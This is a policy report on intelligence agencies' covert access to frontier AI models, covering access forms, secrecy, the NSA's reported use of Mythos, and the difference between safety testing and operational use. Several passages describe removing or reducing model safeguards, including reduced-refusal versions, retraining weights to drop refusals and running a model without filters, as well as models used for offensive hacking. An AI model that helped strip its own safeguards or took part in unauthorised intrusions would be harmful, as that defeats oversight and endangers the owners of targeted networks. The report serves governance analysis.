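# Governing intelligence agencies' covert access to frontier AI models

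## What counts as covert access to a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples in May 2026, but newer models have since overtaken them. Developers, the companies that train these models, sell access to customers that include intelligence agencies. Agencies use the models to summarise reports, write code and, according to press reports, break into foreign computer networks. The terms of much of this access and use are classified.

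Access is covert when someone withholds its existence, terms or use from the public, the agency's overseers or the developer. Intelligence agencies keep nearly everything they do with any tool secret, so nearly any use they make of a model will be covert in some respect, and calling it covert is not an accusation. The important questions are which facts stay hidden and from whom. In 2019, a contractor on a US operation called Sable Spear used generative AI, well below today's frontier, to write evidence summaries on Chinese fentanyl traffickers. Officials praised the results in public and even shared them with Beijing, but the use of generative AI remained secret until *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reported it five years later.

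### The agencies and the testing bodies

An intelligence agency collects information that others try to hide, analyses it and reports the findings to its government. Some agencies also carry out secret operations. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) notes that the office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees 18 US intelligence organisations. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, writes analysis and runs covert operations.

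The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department of Defense. It gathers signals intelligence through wiretaps, undersea cables and partnerships with companies, and it attacks the networks of foreign adversaries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. It also has a defensive role, which includes advising on how to replace encryption that quantum computers might one day break (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. General Joshua Rudd addressed this dual role in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before he took the post. In Britain, the NSA's nearest counterpart is GCHQ, while MI5, the domestic security service, works against terrorism and espionage.

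Two civilian bodies test frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, has voluntary agreements with developers and examines models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in the science ministry, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Both do safety testing, which means examining a model under an agreed purpose and terms to learn what it can do and what risks it poses. Operational access means using a model to carry out an agency's own missions, such as analysis, surveillance or hacking. In a typical example, Defense One (2026) reported an official's hope that analysts will assess scattered pieces of information much faster than the days or weeks this can take now.

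Institutions do not always fit neatly into these definitions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they use AISI to access Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic with strong hacking abilities. Testing can also be secret. Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings.

### Forms of access, by control gained

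How much control an agency has depends largely on who holds the model's weights and who runs its safeguards. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer. Safeguards include training that makes the model refuse certain uses and filters that block them. The training changes the weights themselves, but the filters are usually separate programs that check requests and answers, so someone who has the weights can run the model without them.

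An agency has the least control when it is the customer of a hosted service. The model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company operates, and the agency sends requests and receives answers. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* describes an early example, in which users inside a government cloud reach models that stay in the commercial cloud. A developer-run service can also operate in a classified environment. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes terms under which OpenAI deploys its models only through the cloud, keeps control of the safeguards and updates the filters that check for forbidden uses.

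An agency that depends on the developer can suddenly lose access to the model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

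When an agency uses a copy of a model in a government cloud, its queries do not pass through the developer. In May 2024, Microsoft placed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud with no internet connection, which it had spent 18 months building. About 10,000 people could in theory use the model, which could read an agency's files but did not learn from them. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced that the government had authorised OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, for Top Secret work, and promised that neither the questions nor the answers would be available to OpenAI. OpenAI's models therefore run in one classified setting where OpenAI checks their use, and in another where it cannot see the prompts. Because Microsoft hosts the models in the second setting, the agency still has no direct access to the weights.

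A version with reduced safeguards changes what the model will do for the agency, rather than where it runs. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". A model that refuses to process secret documents is of little use to someone whose job is reading them. Anthropic says these models went through the same safety testing as its others. OpenAI claims that other developers have "reduced or removed" their guardrails in national security work and rely mainly on usage policies, but OpenAI is a competitor and gives no details. A developer can relax safeguards on a hosted model or on a copy, so this form of access can be combined with any of the others.

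An agency that holds a model's weights on an isolated network it runs itself could in principle go much further. It could retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests, run it without filters and keep using it after the contract ends. The nearest public example is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, which announced in August 2025 that its supercomputer Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). A machine with no outside connection must hold the weights of any model it runs, but the announcement does not specify what the laboratory may do with them. Contract terms and technical locks can still restrain the holder of a copy, but the developer can no longer turn the model off remotely.

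Developer staff who work inside an agency supply expertise that model weights alone do not. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos. Whether embedded staff belong at the top of a scale of agency control is debatable. OpenAI presents its security-cleared engineers and researchers as a check on the customer, and they may well be one. But cleared engineers are not allowed to tell uncleared colleagues what they have seen, so the company can remain largely unaware of what a few of its employees know in detail.

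Intermediaries make covert access even harder to define. Anthropic says its Claude models have reached defence and intelligence organisations through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor that built them into software on classified networks. In such cases, the developer may know that an agency has the model but not what the agency does with it.

### Degrees of secrecy

The most open arrangement is a public contract for classified use. OpenAI published the main clauses of its agreement with the Department of War, but what officers ask the model stays secret. In the published terms, the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

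In an unacknowledged contract, neither side confirms the deal. In May 2026, US officials told reporters about one such contract between Anthropic and the NSA (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Many other arrangements are only partly acknowledged. By 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence organisations were using a CIA chatbot called Osiris. The CIA's chief technology officer told Bajak that it ran on models from several commercial suppliers, but would not name them or say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. Anthropic announced Claude Gov but did not name the agencies using it. The NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme (DiMolfetta, 2026).

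A government can also compel a company to help and forbid it to tell anyone, as governments have long done with telephone and internet companies. No order forcing a developer to hand over a frontier model, or a version without safeguards, is publicly known. That is weak evidence that none exists, since the developer would be forbidden to disclose it. Governments also give developers orders publicly. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats the June directive to Anthropic as a reminder that a state can also demand what companies offer voluntarily.

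Finally, an agency may use a model without the developer's knowledge, such as through a front company's account or by stealing the weights. RUSI recounts a case that Anthropic made public, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Open-weight models are an odd case because anyone may download them, and their developers accepted on publication that they could not know who runs them. An agency that uses one in secret therefore hides this from the public and perhaps from its overseers, but breaks no understanding with the developer.

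In the table, "documented" means that a party to the events has described them publicly. "Reported" means that the press has described them, citing unnamed sources, and neither side has confirmed them. "Hypothetical" means that the entry is not based on any public case.

| Form of access | Public contract, classified use | Unacknowledged or half-acknowledged contract | Compelled help under a gag order | Without the developer's knowledge |
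|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | OpenAI's service for the Department of War (documented) | | Order to stop monitoring one customer's account (hypothetical) | Chinese state-sponsored hackers on a commercial model (documented) |
| Copy in a government cloud | OpenAI models in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud (documented) | | | |
| Reduced safeguards | | Claude Gov at unnamed agencies (documented) | Order to build a version that does not refuse (hypothetical) | Open-weight model retrained in secret to drop its refusals (hypothetical) |
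| Weights on an isolated network | o3 at Los Alamos, a weapons laboratory (documented) | | Order to hand over the weights (hypothetical) | Theft of the weights (hypothetical) |
| Developer staff inside | Cleared OpenAI engineers for the Department of War (documented) | Anthropic engineers at the NSA (reported) | | |

The hypothetical entries are mostly in the columns on the right. This pattern is equally consistent with such arrangements being rare and with agencies hiding them well. An entry's column also doesn't show what overseers know, since a legislative committee may have read all of an unacknowledged contract but heard nothing about a particular use under a published one.

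### Models and conversations

Access to a model differs from access to what other people have told it. A model is a tool, whereas users' conversations obtained from a developer give an agency information about those users, such as their health, their business and whom they are angry with. Obtaining them is much closer to reading someone's email, and demanding one person's chats does not help an agency hack a foreign network. The two kinds of access sometimes overlap. An agency can use a model to sort through conversations it has obtained, and its own conversations with a hosted model are stored on someone else's servers.

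### The case for secrecy and its cost

Those conversations are one reason agencies want secrecy, because an agency's questions can reveal what it knows. If an analyst asks a model to translate a private letter, the record of the request shows that her agency has the letter. If only three people ever handled it, the letter's author could use that record to guess who passed it on. Microsoft's William Chappell gave Manson a similar reason for using a static model, which cannot absorb an agency's questions and later reveal them. The CIA's older software worked under the same constraint. It could alert an off-duty analyst that something had happened but could not describe the event, because the description was classified.

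Targets also adapt. A government that learned which model a rival uses to find software flaws could run that model on its own networks and fix the flaws it found. Isolation protects against ordinary theft. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports that hackers got into a system that the CIA and other agencies use for open-source research, but officials said that classified systems were not affected.

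These reasons are strongest for keeping targets, intercepted material and methods secret, and weaker for hiding the existence of a contract or a clause that forbids use on citizens' data. An agency could answer that an enemy who knew the supplier's name would know which company to infiltrate, and Bajak records the fear that adversaries might steal or poison models. This answer is somewhat persuasive, although the Department of War evidently judged that it could accept the publication of OpenAI's terms.

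Secrecy does harm because it deprives outsiders of information they need to act. RUSI describes the process as securitisation, in which a government recasts an issue as an existential threat and decisions about it move to a narrow circle, outside the usual expectations of debate, disclosure and oversight. Its example is the executive order of June 2026, which asks developers to give the US government early access to any model that passes a threshold whose criteria are classified. RUSI objects to each developer negotiating the terms of access alone, without a common standard to rely on when the government applies pressure. It does not object to government access itself.

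Secrecy also weakens competition. A rival cannot offer stricter terms than those of a contract it has never seen, and customers and employees cannot leave a company over a deal they have not heard of. Because OpenAI published its agreement on 28 February 2026, anyone could compare it with the version from two days later, which added an explicit ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. Secrecy limits courts even more, since they can act only when someone brings a case, and a person who does not know that an agency used a model on her data cannot challenge it.

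The press can report some of the facts but often cannot confirm them. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing, citing the head of the NSA, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, saying that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and readers without a security clearance cannot tell which account is more accurate.

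## What access do intelligence agencies have today?

Nearly all the public evidence about agencies' access to frontier models comes from the United States, and it varies widely in strength. Government notices and company announcements show that agencies can use the models. Named officials have described in general terms what they hope to do with them. Almost all the evidence about actual operations, including the reports of hacking, comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists.

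### Claude and its rivals on classified networks

Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* dates Claude's arrival on classified networks to June 2024, when Anthropic said it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models there. Microsoft had placed its isolated GPT-4 service in a government cloud a month earlier, so Anthropic may have meant that no other developer had yet deployed its own model on such a network. Agencies have reportedly used Claude since then for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

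In July 2025, four US developers, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million each. The department and Anthropic then disputed the terms of use. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. By 1 May, the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, but not Anthropic's. These public events concern the department as a whole and don't show which models its intelligence agencies use, and the CIA is not part of the department.

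### Mythos reaches the NSA

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. Selected organisations could use the model through an early-access programme, Project Glasswing. Axios put the number of recipients at around 40 and Harris and Cho at about 50, of which Anthropic named only 12. Two unnamed sources told Axios the NSA was using the model, even though the department that oversees the agency had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One of them said the NSA was among the recipients Anthropic had not named. Axios could not establish how the agency was using Mythos, but other recipients were mostly searching their own networks for weaknesses.

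About a week later Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed officials, that the NSA was testing Mythos on flaws in Microsoft's software. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the model's speed and efficiency had impressed the agency. The officials did not say which flaws it had found or whether the NSA already knew of them, so the result is hard to judge. A model that quickly rediscovered known flaws would be impressive but would add little to the agency's capabilities.

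Knowledge of flaws in Microsoft's products is valuable to both the defensive and offensive sides of the NSA. The flaws endanger the US government's own computers and offer a way into those of any foreign government that runs the same software. An agency that finds one can either tell Microsoft, which can then fix it for everyone, or stay silent and use it.

*White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that by May the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the department's position. The article cited unnamed current and former officials. They said that Anthropic and the NSA were finalising an unacknowledged contract that would bar the use of the model on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted other companies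 to accept similar terms. Officials also hoped that the contract would open the way to an agreement between OpenAI and the NSA.

### The shortage of chips

The same officials said the NSA needed an exception for Anthropic, which its own department had blacklisted, because the classified networks largely lacked the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT require. Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on those chips but can also run on the previous generation. An agency that wanted to run a frontier model on its existing hardware therefore had few alternatives to Anthropic. The chip shortage also prevented the CIA and other agencies from testing or using the latest OpenAI models on classified networks.

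The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion for computing capacity, according to the officials. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was already moving $800 million from other purposes to buy some capacity sooner. The Department of Defense's four contracts with developers in 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, so the request for computing alone was more than eleven times as large. A White House spokesman, Steven Cheung, complained of leaks and "selectively sourced, unverified claims", but he did not deny the figure in the statement that the newspaper quoted.

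Money cannot quickly bring new chips to the agencies' classified networks. The agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud, in data centres that are physically separate from its commercial ones and have stricter security. The new chips need large amounts of electricity and liquid cooling, so Amazon and other providers would first have to build suitable facilities. In the meantime, agencies could work on some problems on unclassified networks, where newer chips are easier to obtain, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets.

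### Reports of hacking, and a sudden loss of access

In the first week of June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with help from the embedded Anthropic engineers. Many outlets repeated the story, but the evidence behind it is thin. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the report to two people familiar with the arrangement. They said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran, which is a weaker claim than saying it had already been used that way.

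Later accounts of the report differ on how far the NSA had gone. The news site Semafor wrote that the agency was "apparently" using Mythos for offensive purposes. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says it had begun to explore such use. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only customising the model and guiding its use. The reports therefore support the claim that the NSA was preparing Mythos for attacks on foreign networks by June, but they don't establish that it had carried one out with the model.

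Curry says the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and then turned to offence. This is plausible because a model that can find a way into a friendly network can also look for one in a hostile network. The technical work is much the same in each case, but the cases differ in whether the owner has agreed and what legal authority the agency needs.

Anthropic released Mythos 5, the next version, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers on 9 June. Three days later, the government issued the order that led the company to disable it for every customer. One unnamed person told DiMolfetta that some NSA analysts had received notice on a Friday that they would lose access. A second unnamed person told him that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

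The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, published a somewhat different account. In this account, the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic was distributing Mythos 5 through the same programme. The official also said that Senator Warner had misunderstood what the NSA's director told him about Mythos and the classified systems. According to SecurityWeek, Warner spoke at the hearing on 11 June. Mythos 5 had been out for only two days, so the test he described probably used the older Preview, unless the NSA had received Mythos 5 before its release.

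The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both of its disabled models. In August DiMolfetta described the NSA's loss of access as temporary, but gave no date for its return and did not say whether every affected team had regained the model. By then the New York Times had reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is more specific than the June report, but it does not make clear whether Mythos had accessed the foreign networks or had only examined copies of the software they run.

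The NSA's access may still be fragile. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld one of the Department of Defense's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so the department can keep enforcing its order to remove the company's products from its systems. Because the NSA is part of the department, its use of Mythos appears to depend on exceptions such as the one Wiles granted.

### "All the models"

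Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an event in Bethesda, Maryland, in late August that the agency wanted "all the models." This is the clearest statement by a named official. He did not say which models the NSA was using, name the companies it was talking to or disclose whether any of them had given it an unreleased system. DiMolfetta pointed out that "access" could cover several arrangements. Kosiba's statement is therefore good evidence of what the NSA wants, but it gives very little indication of what the agency already has.

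This ambition follows government policy. In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed defence and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and to buy from a diverse group of suppliers. The NSA's experience that month also showed the danger of relying on one supplier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers in August, a month after their public release, through a service that had passed the government's security review for cloud products. Civilian officials then had another option, but the models' availability does not show that the NSA was using them.

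Both the NSA and the CIA are reorganising around AI. ExecutiveBiz (2026), a trade publication, relays reports from unnamed sources that the NSA will create new mission centres, including one for AI. The plan was to begin in October 2026 and reach full capacity in January 2027. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, announced his agency's changes himself. The CIA has turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure and no longer does the old directorate's work on offensive hacking and open sources. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships is the single point of contact for companies and has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. Ratcliffe said the agency would take "smart risks" and adjust as it went, because it could not wait for a risk-free approach.

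In December 2026, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries that affected the security of some encryption systems in current use, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The NSA issued an advisory urging government agencies to upgrade, and to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix immediately. CBS News reported that Anthropic had separately announced a method that a quantum computer could use even against encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cyber agency said jointly that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems.

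These public documents show that the NSA can benefit from a model without running it, because the developer may share the model's findings with the agency. A discovery that weakens an encryption system can help the NSA identify what to repair at home and perhaps also what it might soon be able to read abroad. The NSA warned that adversaries are storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, but CBS News noted that U.S. intelligence agencies do the same.

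### Sorting, drafting and finding flaws

Officials have been most willing to talk about using AI to sort collected intelligence. The NSA intercepts far more foreign communications and electronic signals from radar and weapons systems than its analysts can read. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reported that David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said in September that AI could let it "triage so much more" and get "to the nuggets" faster. In triage, a model marks the items that deserve attention, and analysts then read them. The officials who spoke about the chip shortage said AI was particularly valuable for finding intercepts that analysts had overlooked.

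Much of what Imbordino described had not happened yet. He said the agency was looking at how to use AI in this way, and that analysts would probably use such tools soon. The claim that tasks will take much less time is therefore a forecast rather than a measured result, and it comes from a senior official with an interest in the programme.

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency planned to put "AI coworkers" into the software its analysts use. According to ExecutiveBiz, these would help draft and edit judgments and pick out trends for people to review, but would not do the thinking. That separation may be difficult to maintain in practice, because a first draft already contains choices about which reports to mention and how confident to sound. An analyst with a deadline may change the wording but leave those choices alone.

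The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, wants its models to carry out tasks as well as write text. Its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, said it was spending 90 days building an AI platform for the whole agency. It was also adapting its own tool, ChatDIA, to a standard that lets models connect to other software. Kinney expects to build "agents", systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, and to have some work with other agents. A model that can search databases and pass its findings to another model could do far more in an hour than one that waits for an analyst's next question, but it could also repeat a mistake across many files before anyone noticed.

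Mythos is best known for finding software flaws. According to Curry, Anthropic says the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and can help people without expertise build sophisticated attacks. Officials have spoken much more cautiously about this use than about sorting. Kosiba and Imbordino publicly discussed the value of AI, but the accounts of Mythos searching for weaknesses in foreign networks come from unnamed people.

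### The case for early access

Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has argued that the NSA needs early access to frontier AI models. At a security conference shortly before the June executive order, he said that "it would be insane" for the agency not to have "the most capable hacking tools", according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. He called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are". He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role, and warned that a prolonged quarrel with Anthropic would become a serious national security liability.

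The defensive argument depends on timing, because whoever first uses a new model that can find unnoticed flaws has a chance to fix them before someone else exploits them. Semafor put the best open-source models less than a year behind the frontier, so attackers may soon be able to find the same flaws without any developer's permission. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could sharply change the threat within months.

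Events later in the year strengthened the argument. In November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses AI to automate the stages of a break-in, from scouting a network to removing its data. In some cases intruders gained privileged access in less than three hours. In December the New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX against US government systems, including an FBI crime database (Gulf News, *US agency breaches raise alarm*). The FBI's alert did not make this connection, and China denied the allegations. If the officials are right, defenders who take days to examine an alarm are already too slow.

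This supports giving a model to the people who protect American networks, but it is a weaker reason for using the same model to attack foreign ones. Himes's phrase "hacking tools" covers both uses. Tom's Hardware gives the usual argument for attacking, that rivals will have similar models and the United States should gain an advantage early. Breaking into a foreign network can sometimes help defence, for example by revealing an attack before it happens. But it doesn't repair any American network, and an agency that keeps a flaw secret to exploit it leaves its own side exposed to anyone else who finds it.

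The distribution of Mythos in April 2026 did not match the defensive argument very well. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian body that helps protect banks, power plants and other essential services. Two unnamed sources told Axios that CISA did not have the model, although the NSA did. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. Axios could not determine whether turmoil inside CISA had slowed its efforts. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Its acting director told lawmakers that resources were "more limited than I would like".

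CISA can benefit from a model without having its own copy, because the NSA can pass on what it learns, as it did with the encryption advisory in December. But CISA would then depend on an agency that has reasons to keep some flaws secret. After the December reports of intrusions, Bennie Thompson, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called for rebuilding CISA.

### What the public record cannot show

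No official has said how much the agencies use frontier models. The available figures cover how many people could use a system or had tried one, but not how much intelligence work depends on it. An analyst who asks for a translation once a month counts the same as a program that sends a model thousands of intercepts an hour. Spending on computing is not a much better guide, because an agency can buy chips years before it puts them to full use.

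The reports name China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as countries whose networks interest the NSA, but they do not identify any network that Mythos helped to enter. Curry mentions a report that the Department of Defense used Claude before and during the war with Iran, but the department has not explained precisely how AI helped to find targets there.

It is also unclear which versions the agencies run. The New York Times wrote of "versions" of Mythos, and Kosiba would not say which models the NSA uses. Public test results are therefore hard to apply to the agencies' work, because the NSA might be using an older release or one that Anthropic's engineers have adapted, and either could behave differently from the model outsiders have examined.

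The most serious gap concerns errors. Kosiba said that a person would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output to make sure the agency complied with the law. But when a model is used for triage, checking its output does not reveal what it missed. Suppose an agency collects a million messages, of which 100 matter. A model correctly marks 99% of the important ones and wrongly marks 1% of the rest. Analysts would receive about 10,100 messages, of which only 99 would matter, and could discover the false alarms by reading them. The important message the model missed would be among the roughly 990,000 that nobody read, and the agency would be unlikely to find it unless it regularly checked a sample of the rejected messages. No agency has said publicly whether it does this.

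## How does operational access differ from safety testing?

The NSA wants frontier models for its own missions. Since June 2026, its director has also been responsible for deciding which new models are powerful enough for the government to examine before release. The agency can receive the same model for either purpose, but the terms normally differ in almost every respect.

| | Safety testing | Operational access |
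|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn what the model can do and what could go wrong | Carry out the agency's missions |
| Model version | Often unreleased, sometimes with reduced safeguards | Usually released, sometimes adapted to the agency's work |
| Duration | Days or weeks, up to an agreed date | As long as the contract or permission lasts |
| Who may use the results | The testers and the developer, and others if the terms allow | The agency and anyone it shares intelligence with |
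| Retention of outputs | Enough to support the findings, with dangerous material locked away or deleted | Kept as intelligence records under the agency's own rules |
| Publication | Often a summary | Almost never |
| End of access | The developer closes the accounts and the testers delete any copies | The contract expires or someone cuts the agency off, but a copy on its own network may keep working |

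The testing column describes good practice, which is not guaranteed. Much of it follows principles that Hurel and colleagues adapted from cybersecurity, such as giving evaluators no more access than a test needs and setting an end date for that access. They list "access persistence" among seven security risks of outside testing and say it could lead to the model being used as a weapon. But their framework covers private evaluators, not government ones. An account that a small research group forgets to close is a security problem for the developer, but an intelligence agency that keeps its account open has gained a tool it can use in its operations.

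### Why a test can resemble an operation

If a model refuses a tester's request to break into a network, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not what a thief could do with the model after removing them. Testers may therefore receive a version with reduced safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given CAISI and AISI several configurations, including some with no protection. A hacking unit would also want a version with reduced safeguards, because refusals would hinder its work.

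The work itself can also look identical in safety testing and operational use. To measure hacking ability, a tester gives the model a practice network and records how far it gets. If the model succeeds, it may leave behind a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. The same exploit would work on any real network with that flaw. The test differs from an attack in who owns the target and what the tester does with the code afterwards, neither of which is a property of the model.

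Agencies also evaluate tools that they intend to use. Officials described the NSA's reported work with Mythos on foreign networks as an evaluation of what the model could find. But evaluating a model on a rival's networks could also give an agency a list of that rival's weaknesses. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* summarises a provision of the annual US defence act that requires a chief AI officer to set testing standards for publicly available models in classified environments and to ensure that agencies have secure places to evaluate them. Such tests help an agency decide whether a model is fit for its work, but they may never lead to a warning to anyone else.

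Budgets don't separate safety testing from operational use either. The chip shortage described by The Philadelphia Inquirer had raised fears that agencies were falling behind in both testing and deploying models, so the $9 billion request doesn't show what testing alone costs.

### Civilian testers in Washington and London

CAISI's access is closer to safety testing than the NSA's, because CAISI has no spies or hackers of its own to supply with models. It looks for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

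These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed. CAISI is also politically exposed. Officials pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days, and the Washington Post reported that the White House was worried about his past at Anthropic. When the five agreements were in place, officials were not blocking releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

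Publishing its work was one way CAISI differed from an intelligence agency, but it has reportedly been ordered to stop. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources described the halt as a pause while the government implemented the president's new order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Outsiders cannot check CAISI's work until the pause ends.

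AISI in London also depends on developers' consent. It covers several areas of security, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends across the models it had tested. The main public reason to doubt its independence from the intelligence agencies is a single sentence Axios published in April 2026 about British agencies' access to Mythos through AISI.

Axios did not name the agencies, but GCHQ is the obvious candidate, perhaps through its National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks. "Through" could mean several things. GCHQ's specialists may have helped AISI test the model, which would be unsurprising given their expertise in breaking into computers. AISI may have passed on its findings. Or an agency may have used AISI's access to run Mythos on its own problems, in which case a testing agreement would have given the agency operational access, with or without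 Anthropic's approval. Most other recipients were scanning their own systems, so defensive use is the most likely explanation, though Axios's one sentence is not enough to be sure.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic revealed Mythos. The order's third section gave officials 60 days to build a system for examining new models.

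The system starts with a benchmark, a set of scored tasks. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold.

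The NSA's director then decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the assessment with the developer "as appropriate", so a company may never see it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, calls it notable that an intelligence agency makes this decision rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent. The order does not name CAISI.

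A developer cannot opt out of this step. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, as saying that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest." He is right about the text, which provides no appeal. In practice a developer still has some leverage, because the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the company's help, though it can buy access to a released one.

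Access comes next and is voluntary. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". A company that planned to give the model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The period is counted back from the release to partners, so the public might wait much longer. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order sets no time limit for the testing before a designation.

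The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in this choice against companies in conflict with the administration. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* later gave the concern some support, citing a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their partner lists. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

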